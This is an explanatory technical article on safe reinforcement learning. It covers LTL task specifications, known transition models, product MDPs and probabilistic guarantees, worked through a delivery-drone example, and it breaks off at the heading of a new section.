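# Reinforcement learning with safety guarantees from known transition functions and LTL task specifications: the assumptions and their limits

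## What is being guaranteed, and what must be known first?

Reinforcement learning trains a decision-making program, the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and gradually shifts towards actions that bring more reward. This procedure does not guarantee that the agent will avoid harm, either during training or afterwards. Since the mid-2010s, some researchers have applied tools from formal verification, the branch of computer science that proves properties of programs and circuits. They write the task, or only its safety requirement, as a formula in linear temporal logic (LTL), a formal language for describing sequences of states. They also assume a model of how the environment responds to each action, and use it to prove that the agent will satisfy the formula, either always or with at least a stated probability.

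The proof applies to the model, whereas a safety record from a hospital ward or city airspace shows how the system behaved in practice. Where the model is wrong, the system can be unsafe despite the proof.

### A drone, a wind and a grid

A delivery drone from *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) serves as a running example. The town is a grid of cells, some of which contain buildings. At each step the drone heads north, east, south or west, and a southwest wind may push it off course. From cell 4A, the action "north" takes it to 4B with probability p and to 5B, which contains a building, with probability 1 − p.

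Formally, this is a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states (here, the cells), a set of actions, an initial state and a transition function P. For every state s and action a, P(s, a, s′) is the probability that the next state is s′. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the drone got there. The transition function also determines a transition graph, which records only which next states are possible. For example, moving north from 4A can end in 4B or 5B. Some guarantees do not need the probabilities of these outcomes, p and 1 − p.

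A reward function assigns a number to each step, such as a bonus for arriving or a small penalty for every move. The return of a run is the discounted sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks later rewards. A policy is a rule that picks an action, or assigns a probability to each action, given the current state or the whole history. Fixing a policy turns the MDP into a random process that generates runs. The usual aim is to find a policy with the highest expected return.

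If the transition function P and the reward are both known, the best policy can be calculated by dynamic programming, without trial and error. Reinforcement learning seeks the best policy without access to P, using only experienced transitions. *Certified Reinforcement Learning with Logic Guidance* (Hasanbeig, Abate and Kroening, 2019) draws the same distinction between the two fields.

The model so far has cells but no way to represent a crash, so we add atomic propositions, which are yes-or-no facts about a state. Let c mean "the drone is in a forbidden cell", a mean "the drone is above the delivery point" and b mean "the parcel is released". The labelling function L maps each state to the set of propositions true there, so for the forbidden cell 5B, L(5B) = {c}. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, describe L as a classifier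 of states. The description is apt because real systems often need a camera-based classifier to do the labelling. The state must also record whether the parcel is still on board, because L cannot determine b from the drone's cell alone.

Applying the labeling function L to every state of a run gives a trace, a sequence of sets of propositions. An LTL formula is true or false of a trace, so its truth cannot depend on anything the labels leave out.

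### Reading a formula

Pnueli (1977), in *The Temporal Logic of Programs*, proposed temporal logic as a basis for reasoning about how programs behave over time. Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use the standard grammar, in which p stands for any atomic proposition:

φ ::= true | p | ¬φ | φ ∧ φ | X φ | φ U φ

The symbols ¬ and ∧ are "not" and "and". For a trace σ₀σ₁σ₂…, where σᵢ is the set of propositions true at step i, the meaning builds up from the smallest parts:

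- p holds at step i if p is in σᵢ.
- X φ ("next") holds at step i if φ holds at step i + 1.
- φ U ψ ("until") holds at step i if ψ holds at some step j, now or later, and φ holds at every step from i up to but not including j.

Two more operators are abbreviations. F φ ("eventually") stands for true U φ, and G φ ("always") stands for ¬F ¬φ, which means that φ never fails. A run satisfies a formula if the formula holds at step 0 of the run's trace. Most of what follows uses four formulas.

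- G ¬c, read "always not c": the drone never enters a forbidden cell.
- F a, "eventually a": the drone reaches the delivery point sooner or later, with no deadline.
- a U b, "a until b": the drone stays above the delivery point until it releases the parcel, and it does release it. The English word "until" leaves open whether the release ever comes; the operator U does not.
- G F a, "always eventually a": at every moment another visit to the delivery point still lies ahead, so the drone returns infinitely often, as on a patrol.

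The order of the operators matters. F G a would mean that the drone eventually stays above the delivery point forever. Formulas can also combine these operators with ordinary logical connectives. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) gives the example G (r ∨ X g), which holds if, at every step, r is true at that step or g is true at the next.

*A Hierarchy of Temporal Properties* (Manna and Pnueli, 1990) sorts formulas into classes that reflect how long one has to watch a run before knowing whether it satisfies the formula. Every violation of a safety formula shows after finitely many steps, because each violating trace begins with a "bad prefix" that no continuation can repair. G ¬c is the simplest example, but safety formulas can also involve timing, as in the requirement from Alshiekh and colleagues that whenever a valve opens, it stays open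 for at least three seconds. A guarantee formula, such as F a or a U b, requires something to happen eventually, and satisfaction is settled after finitely many steps, once it has happened. (A "guarantee formula" is a kind of requirement, whether or not anyone has proved that an agent meets it.) G F a is in neither class, since no finite stretch of flight can show that the visits will go on or that they have stopped. It belongs to the class called "recurrence".

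A finitary formula belongs to both the safety and the guarantee class, and its truth is always settled within a fixed number of steps H. For example, a ∧ X a ("a now and a at the next step") has H = 2, and "reach the delivery point within 30 steps" is also finitary. "Every request gets an answer within five steps" is a safety formula but not finitary, because it must hold for every request, however late it arrives. Spot, a software library for LTL, can classify formulas in this hierarchy, and its documentation shows the results for 55 patterns from a 1998 collection of specifications. Of these, 37 are safety formulas, 12 are recurrence formulas, one is a guarantee formula and none is finitary. Research restricted to safety formulas therefore still covers about two-thirds of that collection.

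### Always, probably, or on average

"The agent is safe" can mean at least three things, and papers on safe reinforcement learning do not always mean the same one.

Certain satisfaction means that every run possible in the model satisfies the formula. Könighofer and colleagues obtain it by treating the environment as an opponent that may choose any outcome the transition graph permits, however unlikely, so the probabilities don't matter. This requirement is so demanding that cell 4A in their example is itself dangerous, because moving either north or east from there can end in a building in an unfavorable wind.

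The weaker promise, written P≥λ(φ), is that a policy's satisfaction probability, meaning the probability that a run of the policy makes φ true, is at least λ. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues state the resulting problem in its usual form, which is to find the policy with the highest expected return among those that satisfy φ with probability at least 1 − p, where p is the tolerated risk. Hasanbeig and colleagues instead look for the policy with the highest satisfaction probability. Finding that policy does not guarantee safety, because the highest achievable probability may be only 0.6.

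In a finite model, a policy that satisfies a safety formula with probability one satisfies it on every possible run, because any possible violation would have a finite bad prefix with positive probability. Satisfying F a with probability one still allows runs that never reach a. For example, a drone that the wind blows back with probability one half on each attempt will arrive with probability one, but the wind could still blow it back every time.

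The probability of staying safe also falls as the agent runs longer. With an independent risk of one in a thousand per step, the chance of staying safe for a thousand steps is about 37%, and the chance of staying safe forever is zero. Könighofer and colleagues therefore often state probabilistic guarantees over a finite horizon, such as the length of the mission or the expected battery life. A figure like "99% safe" is incomplete without a time horizon, unless the model contains a region where the agent can remain at no risk.

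The third meaning, probably the most common, is low expected cost. The designer assigns a cost to each undesirable step and requires the expected total to stay below a limit. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, count seven forms of constraint and rank this one among the most popular, partly because costs add up the same way as rewards and existing algorithms handle them easily.

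### Why an expected cost says less

Suppose the forbidden cells are restricted airspace, so a flight can continue after a violation. Each flight lasts 100 steps, and each step in restricted airspace has a cost of 1. Under one policy, every flight spends exactly one step in restricted airspace. Under another, 99 flights in 100 never enter it and the remaining one spends all 100 steps there. Both policies have an expected cost of 1, so both meet a limit of 1 on expected cost, but the first satisfies G ¬c with probability 0 and the second with probability 0.99. Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2023), in *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, make the same objection more generally, that a limit on cumulative cost can allow violations in every run if each is small enough.

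A sufficiently strict cost limit does imply a probability bound. Any run with a violation contains at least one violating step, so

P(at least one violation) ≤ E[number of violating steps],

an inequality that Wachi and colleagues use to relate the two kinds of constraint. Keeping the expected number below δ thus keeps the probability below δ. Chen and colleagues phrase the condition as a share of time: over T + 1 steps, the expected share of safe steps must be at least 1 − δ/(T + 1). For a 100-step flight and a 5% risk limit, that is 99.95%.

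A policy that meets the risk limit may still break the cost limit. The second drone policy is well within a 5% risk limit, but its expected number of violating steps is twenty times the 0.05 that the strict cost limit would allow. A designer who uses the cost limit in place of the risk limit has to reject this policy and forgo whatever reward it would have earned. Chen and colleagues bound the loss of reward by λ\*δT/(T + 1), where λ\* is a multiplier that measures how hard the cost limit is to meet. The risk-limited and cost-limited problems are the same when δ = 0.

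Discounting further weakens the link between the cost limit and the probability of a violation. Many cost constraints weight a violation at step t by γᵗ. With γ = 0.99, a violation that is certain to occur at step 500 adds less than 0.007 to the discounted cost, so a limit of 0.01 permits it. On a horizon of T steps, tightening the limit to δγᵀ guarantees that the probability of a violation is at most δ, but this limit approaches zero as T grows.

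The trouble comes from adding up costs step by step, not from taking an expectation. If the designer assigns a cost of 1 once per run, when a bad prefix is complete, the expected undiscounted cost equals the violation probability. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) use the same device in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*. They write constraints as expectations of a function of the whole trajectory, which makes cumulative costs and probability bounds two cases of one problem, though they note that the two are not equivalent. To assign the cost only once, the state must record whether a violation has already occurred and, for a formula with timing in it, how far a possible violation has progressed. The product MDP records this by joining the environment to an automaton that tracks the formula. For F a, the designer can instead reward the first time a holds, but G F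 a has no single step at which to assign a cost or reward.

### Safe when finished, or safe throughout

A guarantee about the final policy does not cover the agent's behavior during training. This may not matter if the agent trains in a simulator, but it does if the agent learns on a real drone or a real patient, because it knows least and explores most during training. Alshiekh and colleagues define safe reinforcement learning to require that the agent satisfy the safety formula during learning as well as execution. By contrast, the algorithm in *Synthesizing Safe Policies under Probabilistic Constraints with Reinforcement Learning* (2020) ensures safety only after it has converged.

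The two distinctions are independent, so a guarantee can apply throughout learning without covering every run. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) requires every policy that the agent executes, from the first episode on, to keep its expected cost below a limit. The paper states that this does not cap the cost of each individual run. The constraint holds for all episodes with probability at least 1 − 2δ over the randomness of the learning process. This probability is a confidence level, which is easily confused with a satisfaction probability. A confidence level concerns the data used to build the model or the policy, while a satisfaction probability concerns the runs of one policy. In the claim "with 95% confidence, at least 99% of flights are safe", 95% is the confidence level and 99% is the minimum satisfaction probability.

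Writing the requirement in LTL does not by itself guarantee any of this. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) divides the field into soft constraints, probabilistic guarantees and hard guarantees, and places methods that convert a formula into a reward in the soft group. An agent trained with such a reward may try any action in any state while it learns. According to the paper, hard guarantees come from prior knowledge of the system.

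### The assumptions

What knowledge, then? The results at issue name three assumptions.

1. Known transitions. The designer has the transition function, or at least the part of it that bears on safety. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues note that shields, components that block unsafe actions, typically depend on this and that the knowledge is seldom available in practice.
2. Fully labelled observations. At every step the agent sees the state, and the labelling function returns the correct truth value of every atomic proposition.
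3. A task in LTL. Someone has written the requirement as a formula over those propositions.

Others lie beneath these. Papers tend to put them among the preliminaries or leave them out.

- The state space is finite. Könighofer and colleagues assume finitely many states and discrete time for their basic construction. Hasanbeig and colleagues prove convergence for finite state spaces only, and for continuous ones they rely on experiments.
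- The Markov property holds. If a gust tends to last several steps, the drone's next cell depends on the recent past, and a model whose states omit the wind gives wrong probabilities.
- The environment does not change. Krasowski and colleagues state this one openly: the transition function is stationary. A new crane on the route breaks it.
- The formula is correct. A proof that the drone satisfies G ¬c is no help if the dangerous thing was a power line and nobody included power lines in c.
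- Safety is achievable from the start. Krasowski and colleagues' basic result begins from a state in which a verified safe action exists. If there is none, Könighofer and colleagues suggest lowering the requirement where possible, which means proving something else.

For a hard guarantee, Krasowski and colleagues require a conformant model, one that covers everything the real system can do and possibly more. Extra transitions make the agent overcautious, but a missing transition voids the proof. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) formally defines a compatible environment as one in which the model accounts for every transition that can actually occur, "without which no safety guarantee can be provided". A probabilistic bound such as 99% also requires the transition probabilities to be right, or at least to err on the safe side.

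Leaving assumptions implicit also makes it hard to find out why no controller can meet a specification, or why a shield keeps an agent from finishing its task, as *Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out. The paper's method expresses the environment assumptions as logical formulas and checks at runtime whether they still hold.

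All of these conditions are assumptions of a theorem, which concludes that in this MDP, with these labels, the policy satisfies φ with probability at least λ. Könighofer and colleagues point out that a shield can keep the agent out of every state marked "collision" but cannot ensure that a vision system recognises an obstacle. Experiments may also not meet the assumptions of the theory they accompany. Mestres and colleagues bound the constraint violation during training and then run trained policies on a humanoid robot and a small drone, but they acknowledge that the implementation does not meet some of these assumptions. The robots' performance is therefore evidence about those robots, not a test of the theorem, which does not predict how they will perform.

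### What is left to learn

When the transitions are known, the reward or the cost is usually what remains to be learned. *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning for MDPs* (Junges, Jansen and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a robot that crosses a room while a janitor wanders randomly. The robot's designers have a probabilistic model of both, so they can compute in advance which strategies keep the probability of a collision below a limit. They do not know how much energy each patch of floor takes to cross, so the robot learns this by driving over it, exploring only within the strategies already shown to meet that limit. *Correct-by-synthesis reinforcement learning with temporal logic constraints* (Wen, Ehlers and Topcu, 2015) divides the problem in the same way, fixing the temporal-logic requirement beforehand and leaving an unknown reward function to be learned.

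A second reason to learn, even when the reward is known, is that the full problem may be too large to solve by calculation, while the part that matters for safety is small. Temperature and the location of the goal affect how well the drone does its job but not whether it hits a wall, so Könighofer and colleagues drop such features from the safety model and leave performance to the learning algorithm. The designer then needs to know the transitions only for this smaller model, called a safety abstraction.

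An agent may know the transition function without knowing which states are dangerous. *Constrained Upper Confidence Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes a Mars rover that can predict where each action will take it but not how safe each place is. Without these safety labels, the rover cannot compute a safe set of strategies before it sets out, whereas Junges and colleagues' robot can.

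## How does a known model turn an LTL task into a policy with a guarantee?

When the transition function and the labels are both known, the policy most likely to satisfy an LTL formula can be calculated rather than learned by trial and error. Computer scientists had developed most of the method by the late 1990s to check programs that make random choices. Ding, Smith and colleagues adapted it to robots in *LTL Control in Uncertain Environments with Probabilistic Satisfaction Guarantees* (2011).

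A policy for an LTL task may need to remember what has already happened. For example, where a delivery drone should fly next depends on whether it has collected its parcel, and its grid cell does not record that. The product MDP supplies this memory by combining the environment with an automaton that tracks the formula. The task then becomes the much simpler problem of reaching a certain set of states in the product MDP with the highest possible probability.

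A town of four places keeps the arithmetic short. Besides the start there is a pick-up point A, where the proposition a is true, a drop-off point B, where b is true, and a forbidden cell C, where c is true. (In the earlier formulas a and b stood for other facts.) The task is

F(a ∧ F b) ∧ G ¬c

which means that the drone reaches the pick-up point, reaches the drop-off point after that, and never enters the forbidden cell. The simpler F a ∧ F b would allow the two visits in either order. The drone has two actions at the start and two at A, and it stays at B or C once it gets there.

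| From | Action | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| start | short | A with 0.9, C with 0.1 |
| start | long | A with 0.6, otherwise stays |
| A | cross | B with 0.95, C with 0.05 |
| A | detour | B with 0.5, otherwise stays |

### From the formula to an automaton

An automaton here is a finite set of states with a rule for moving between them as the labels of a run arrive, one per step. Esparza, Křetínský and Sickert (2018), in *One Theorem to Rule Them All*, build it by rewriting. After each label, they replace the formula by whatever the rest of the run still has to satisfy:

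- A proposition becomes "true" if it is in the label and "false" if it is not.
- F φ becomes (φ after this label) ∨ F φ.
- G φ becomes (φ after this label) ∧ G φ.

Each distinct formula that turns up is a state of the automaton. The drone's task yields four:

- q₀ is the original formula, which stays as it is while neither a nor c holds.
- q₁ is F b ∧ G ¬c, which is what remains after a.
- q₂ is G ¬c, which is what remains once b has followed.
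- q₃ is "false". Any label containing c leads here, and there is no way out.

The automaton also needs an acceptance condition, which defines which infinite sequences of states count as success. Rewriting alone can't distinguish an event that hasn't happened yet from one that never will. For example, if a holds forever and b never does, the formula a U b stays unchanged at every step, but the run fails. For the drone, success means visiting q₂ infinitely often. The only exit from q₂ leads to q₃, so this amounts to reaching q₂ and staying there. Ding and colleagues use the more general Rabin condition, a list of pairs of sets (L, K). A run succeeds if, for at least one pair, it visits L only finitely often and K infinitely often.

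The automaton can be very large. Each state uses "and" and "or" to combine subformulas of the original formula. Esparza and colleagues show that if n of the subformulas are not themselves an "and" or an "or", the automaton has at most 2^(2ⁿ) states. The drone's formula has six such subformulas, so the bound is 2⁶⁴, or about 18 billion billion, but its automaton needs only four states. For LTL in general, no construction can avoid double-exponential growth in the worst case, but the formulas that engineers write tend to be far from that case. In Ding and colleagues' case study, a surveillance task with four propositions and three clauses gave an automaton of 52 states.

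A nondeterministic automaton, which may have several possible moves for the same label, needs a number of states that is only singly exponential in the length of the formula, but it may have to guess future labels. For example, the formula X a ∨ X ¬a is true of every run, but a nondeterministic automaton for it could commit to one of the two disjuncts at step 0. If the wind then makes a true with probability 0.5, the guess is right half the time, and the calculated probability of satisfying the formula is 0.5 instead of 1.

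*Good-for-MDP State Reduction for Stochastic LTL Planning* (Weinhuber, De Giacomo and colleagues, 2025) uses automata whose nondeterministic choices the agent can make without lowering the best achievable probability in any finite MDP. According to the paper, all current tools build automata of this type because the practical savings are enormous. The worst case is still doubly exponential. For formulas of the form G F φ, where some finite stretch of the run settles whether φ holds, the paper gives a singly exponential construction.

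### Joining the automaton to the environment

A state of the product MDP is a pair (s, q) of an environment state and an automaton state. Under action u, the probability of moving from (s, q) to (s′, q′) is

P(s, u, s′) if the label L(s′) takes the automaton from q to q′, and 0 otherwise.

This line uses both kinds of prior knowledge. The transition function gives the probability, and the labelling function determines the automaton's move. If the labelling function did not assign c to the forbidden cell, the product would contain the state (C, q₀) instead of (C, q₃), and every later step would treat the crash as normal flight.

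Four places and four automaton states make 16 pairs, but the drone can reach only (start, q₀), (A, q₁), (B, q₂) and (C, q₃). Here the drone's location already determines the automaton state, so the product adds no information. But if a gust could blow the drone from the start straight to B, the product would need both (B, q₀), where the drone still has to go back for the parcel, and (B, q₂), where it has finished. A policy that depends only on the product state is therefore a finite-memory policy in the original environment.

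Ding and colleagues slightly relax the assumption about labels. In their model, a proposition may be true at a place only some of the time, as when a parking spot is sometimes taken, and the robot finds out on arrival. They include the robot's observations in the environment state, so the rest of the method is unchanged. The designer must also know the probability that each proposition is true at each place, and the observations must be correct and independent of each other.

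### Where a run can stay and succeed

An end component is a set of product states, with some of their actions. If the agent takes only those actions, it stays in the set forever and can get from any state in it to any other. Weinhuber and colleagues restate two facts about end components from the 1990s. Under any policy, a run enters an end component with probability one. Once inside, the agent can stay and keep taking every one of the component's actions with probability one.

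An end component is accepting if staying in it in this way satisfies the acceptance condition. For a Rabin pair, this means that the component contains at least one state of K and none of L. Every run settles in some end component, so the highest probability of satisfying the formula equals the highest probability of reaching an accepting one, which reduces an infinitely long requirement to a reachability problem.

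The drone's product has two end components, the single states (B, q₂) and (C, q₃), and only the first is accepting. The start is not an end component because "long" leads out of it with probability 0.6, even though the same action can leave the drone there many times. Finding end components requires only the transition graph, so the probabilities have not mattered yet.

### The best probability

Let x be the highest probability of reaching an accepting component from a given state. It is 1 inside such a component and 0 wherever no path leads to one. Everywhere else, x must be at least as large as what each available action offers:

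- x(A) ≥ 0.95 (cross)
- x(A) ≥ 0.5 + 0.5 · x(A) (detour)
- x(start) ≥ 0.9 · x(A) (short)
- x(start) ≥ 0.6 · x(A) + 0.4 · x(start) (long)

The true values are the smallest numbers that meet all these conditions, and a linear program finds them by minimising the sum of the x's. Here both are 1. An action is a candidate for the best policy if its condition holds with equality, as it does here for "long" and then "detour". The policy must also choose actions that make progress towards the target, because equality can hold for an action that makes none. For example, an extra action "hover" that left the drone at the start would give x(start) ≥ x(start), which always holds with equality. Inside an accepting component, Ding and colleagues let the robot take the permitted actions in rotation.

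Value iteration computes the same values iteratively. It starts with x = 0 at every state outside the target, then repeatedly replaces each of these x with the highest expected value any action gives under the current values. At the start state, the values are 0, 0.855, 0.927, 0.963 and so on. After k rounds, x is the highest probability of reaching the target within k steps, so stopping early gives a lower bound on the true value.

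Finding the accepting end components and solving the linear program both take time polynomial in the size of the product, so the main difficulty is the product's size. In Ding and colleagues' surveillance robot example, 15 environment states and 52 automaton states gave 780 product states, and a laptop took about seven seconds to find a policy that satisfies the formula with probability one.

### Four policies and a coin toss

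The drone's most reliable policy is also its slowest. The table below lists the four policies that always take the same action in the same place. A step is one action, and the count stops when the drone reaches B or C.

| Policy | Satisfaction probability | Expected steps |
|---|---|---|
| short, cross | 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855 | 1 + 0.9 = 1.90 |
| short, detour | 0.9 × 1 = 0.900 | 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.80 |
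| long, cross | 1 × 0.95 = 0.950 | 1.67 + 1 = 2.67 |
| long, detour | 1 × 1 = 1.000 | 1.67 + 2 = 3.67 |

"Long" takes 1/0.6 ≈ 1.67 steps on average and "detour" takes 2. A crash ends the count early, which makes the risky policies look slightly faster. Every successful short-cross flight takes two steps, but the average is 1.9 because a tenth of the flights crash after one.

Suppose the operator requires a satisfaction probability of at least 0.9 and otherwise wants speed. Short-cross is too risky, and the fastest of the other three is long-cross, at 2.67 steps. Long-cross has a satisfaction probability of 0.95, so the drone can give up some safety for speed. It can toss a biased coin at the start, flying short-cross with probability q and long-cross otherwise. The satisfaction probability is then 0.95 − 0.095q, which stays at or above 0.9 as long as q is at most 10/19, or about 0.53. At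 that limit the expected number of steps is 2.26. No fixed policy that meets the requirement is nearly as fast. A policy with memory but no coin, which tries "long" once and switches to "short" if the drone is still at the start, achieves part of the speedup, with a satisfaction probability of 0.912 and 2.36 expected steps.

*Multi-Objective Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (Etessami, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2008) treats such trade-offs in general. If two policies achieve two pairs of values, tossing a suitably biased coin to choose between them achieves any point on the line that joins the pairs, so the achievable pairs form a convex region. A linear program can search that region. Its unknowns are the expected number of times the agent takes each action, and its constraints require the agent to leave each place as often as it arrives there. For the drone, the solution is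 0.526 for "short", 0.789 for "long", 0.947 for "cross" and 0 for "detour". These numbers add up to the 2.26 steps. They also give the policy, in which the drone chooses "short" with probability 0.526/(0.526 + 0.789) = 0.4 whenever it is at the start. This has the same effect as the single toss with probability 0.53. On the product, such randomised choices without further memory suffice for any number of reachability targets.

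Xuan and Wang (2026), in *Optimal Constrained sc-LTL Planning in MDPs via Switching Policies*, maximise the probability of satisfying one formula while keeping the probability of satisfying another above a threshold. Both formulas are of a type that a finite part of a run can satisfy. In their small example, the threshold is 0.9, and the best policy uses both memory and randomness to achieve the main goal with probability 0.6. Without randomness, the limit is 0.5. Memory matters less here than the paper's wording suggests, because a policy without memory cannot reach 0.6 exactly but can get arbitrarily close by leaving for the goal with a very small probability at each step.

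Xuan and Wang's general result is that three modes are enough. The agent follows a mixed policy until the run has satisfied one of the two formulas, then pursues only the other.

A guarantee that relies on a coin toss holds before the toss but may not hold after it. If the coin comes up "short", that flight has a satisfaction probability of 0.855, below what the operator asked for. This may be fine for a fleet of parcel drones, since the operator cares about the average, but it would be harder to justify to a passenger.

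### One wrong number

Suppose the true probability that the crossing from A ends in the forbidden cell is 0.15, not the 0.05 that the model assumes. The policy stays the same. The drone still reaches A with probability 0.947, but it now completes the crossing with probability 0.85, so the satisfaction probability is 0.947 × 0.85 ≈ 0.81. The operator's proof of 0.9 is still correct for the model, and nothing in the calculation reveals that the model is wrong.

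With the right number, the same linear program would have returned short-detour, which meets the threshold exactly and takes 2.8 steps. Long-detour keeps its probability of 1 under either number, because it never uses the crossing and depends only on which outcomes are possible. The wrong number invalidated the guarantee that used the probabilities to save time, but not the one that came from the transition graph. Designers usually have to estimate such probabilities from experiments or simulations, though Ding and colleagues chose the ones in their case study.

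### Minimising cost when the task never ends

A drone that delivers parcels all day never finishes, so its total cost grows without limit and cannot be used to compare policies. Ding, Smith and colleagues (2011), in *MDP Optimal Control under Temporal Logic Constraints*, instead minimise the average cost per cycle over policies that satisfy an LTL formula with probability one. The formula has the form G F π ∧ ψ, where π marks the end of a cycle, such as a visit to the pick-up point, and ψ is any LTL formula. They assume that such a policy exists and that the transition probabilities and costs are known.

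The end components divide the work in two. Whatever the robot spends on its way to an accepting component vanishes from the average as the number of cycles grows, so any policy that gets there with probability one will do. Inside the component, the cost per cycle λ and the relative cost h(i) of being in state i satisfy

h(i) = min over u of [ g(i, u) + Σⱼ P(i, u, j) · h(j) − λ · P(i, u, π) ]

where g(i, u) is the cost of the action and P(i, u, π) is the probability that the next state completes a cycle. The usual equation for average cost subtracts λ at every step. Here the subtraction applies only when a cycle ends. If there are several accepting components, the robot heads for the one with the lowest λ.

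The lowest-cost cycle may conflict with the rest of the formula. For instance, if ψ requires regular visits to a charging station, the lowest-cost delivery round may leave the station out. The algorithm improves the policy step by step and accepts only changes that keep an accepting state among those the robot revisits forever. If no such change is left, it returns the current policy marked "not optimal". That policy still satisfies the formula with probability one, but a lower-cost one may exist. The paper proves that the algorithm finds the optimum when every fixed policy inside the component leads to a single recurring set of states.

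In the case study, a robot moves among ten locations and must alternate between picking up and dropping off. The automaton has 13 states, and 31 of the 130 product states are reachable. From one initial policy, two or three rounds of improvement cut the cost per cycle from 330 to 62.4. At three of the ten locations, the best action depends on whether the robot is carrying something, information that the automaton adds to the robot's location.

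### Learning a reward that nobody has written down

If the designer does not know the costs, the robot has to discover them by acting, and the constraint must hold while it learns. *Correct-by-synthesis reinforcement learning with temporal logic constraints* models the environment as an opponent, which makes transition probabilities unnecessary. It first computes a permissive strategy, which allows several actions in each state and ensures that every run satisfies the formula whichever of them the robot takes. The robot then learns which allowed actions to choose by a form of Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the long-run reward of each action in each state. The version in the paper assumes that the opponent always makes the worst possible move.

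A safety formula has a maximally permissive strategy, which includes every strategy that wins against the opponent. Removing the actions outside it therefore excludes no winning strategy, and the learner converges to the best reward possible under the formula. In the paper's first experiment, one robot must avoid another on a square grid, and its unknown reward favors standing diagonally opposite the other robot. On a 4-by-4 grid, the learned values matched the theoretical optimum. The number of game states and the running time rise steeply with grid size, from 120 states and about four seconds in total for 3-by-3 to 19,440 states and about 18 minutes for 10-by-10.

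Formulas that require something to happen eventually are harder to handle. For example, suppose the formula is F b and the agent receives a reward of 10 for every step it delays b. Delaying one more step always earns more reward, but delaying forever violates the formula, so no finite-memory strategy is optimal. The permissive strategy still guarantees the formula here, but it leaves out some winning strategies, possibly including the most rewarding ones.

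Setting a deadline recovers much of the lost reward. In another experiment, the robot must visit one of two corners infinitely often. Replacing this requirement with a limit on the number of moves between visits gives a safety formula. On a 3-by-3 grid, the original formula gave a discounted reward of 5.74. A limit of 4 moves gave 8.09 and a limit of 20 gave 9.86, close to the ceiling of 10, while the learning time rose from about 10 seconds to 276.

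Junges and colleagues allow some risk, which makes permissive strategies harder to find because actions from different safe policies can be unsafe together. With a limit of 0.1 on the probability of entering the forbidden cell, three of the drone's four policies are safe, and between them they use all four actions. A drone that may take any action that some safe policy takes can therefore combine "short" with "cross" and run a risk of 0.145. Junges and colleagues give a similar example, with a risk of 0.36 against a limit of 0.3, and prove that the number of such conflicting combinations can grow exponentially with the number of states. In general, therefore, there is no compact description of all safe policies together.

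Junges and colleagues settle for one safe set of actions at a time. They use an SMT solver, a program that searches for values that make a list of logical and arithmetic conditions true. For each state s there is a number p(s), an upper bound on the probability of reaching a bad state from s, and for each action a yes-or-no variable records whether the robot may take it. The conditions are:

1. At the initial state, p is at most the risk limit.
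2. Every state has at least one allowed action.
3. At every bad state, p = 1.
4. If action u is allowed in s, then p(s) ≥ Σ P(s, u, s′) · p(s′), summed over the next states s′.

The transition function appears in the fourth condition. This condition covers every allowed action, so the bound holds however the learner chooses among them. For the drone, the solver could allow either both actions at the start and only "detour" at A, or only "long" at the start and both actions at A.

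The robot then explores the allowed actions with Q-learning and learns their costs. Next, the algorithm excludes the policies it has already considered, gets a new set from the solver, and repeats the process. It also uses what the robot has learned so far to compute a lower bound on the cost of any policy, safe or not. If the cost of the best safe policy found so far equals this bound, that policy is optimal and the search can stop.

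The experiments used three kinds of task: a robot must avoid a wandering janitor, a machine must follow a line without straying too far, and an explorer must stay in radio contact. The table shows the last reported round for each instance. "Bounds" lists the lower bound and the cost of the best safe policy found by that round.

| Task | States | Risk limit | Lowest safe cost | Rounds | Solver time (s) | Bounds |
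|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Janitor | 625 | 0.1 | 88.6 | 2 | 2,578 | 84 to 88.6 |
| Line, shorter | 455 | 0.01 | 716.0 | 13 | 306 | 715.9 to 716.5 |
| Line, longer | 625 | 0.12 | 966.0 | 8 | 738 | 965.6 to 966.7 |
| Explorer, smaller | 823 | 0.08 | 54.5 | 3 | 105 | 0.3 to 57.3 |
| Explorer, larger | 1,495 | 0.12 | 72.9 | 7 | 1,319 | 0.42 to 78.2 |

In the janitor task, the first round found the best policy after 813 seconds of solving. The explorer's lower bound is nearly useless because it ignores safety, and an explorer that never communicates incurs very little cost. The solver also often allowed many actions in states that the robot could no longer reach, which made a set look permissive even though the robot had few actions to choose from.

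The risk limit applies to each run separately, so with a limit of 0.1, a thousand exploratory runs may include a hundred collisions. The implementation also considers only policies without randomisation. If each of the drone's steps carried a penalty of one, the implementation would find long-cross, with a penalty of 2.67, and miss the coin toss, with 2.26. The authors acknowledge that randomised policies can have a lower penalty, but a coin can be weighted in infinitely many ways, and the solver would need a fixed limit on how many to consider.

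All these programs keep at least one variable for every state, which rules out very large environments. Li and Fu (2018), in *Approximate Dynamic Programming with Probabilistic Temporal Logic Constraints*, replace the table of values with a weighted sum of a few chosen functions, so the number of unknowns no longer depends on the number of states. They check the constraints on sampled runs. Their formulas use PCTL, a related logic that can state probability limits directly. They prove that the procedure converges to an approximately optimal policy that meets the constraints. This guarantee is weaker than that of the exact methods because it applies to the limit of the procedure, not to the policy a designer has when the sampling stops.

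## How can an agent be kept safe while it is still learning?

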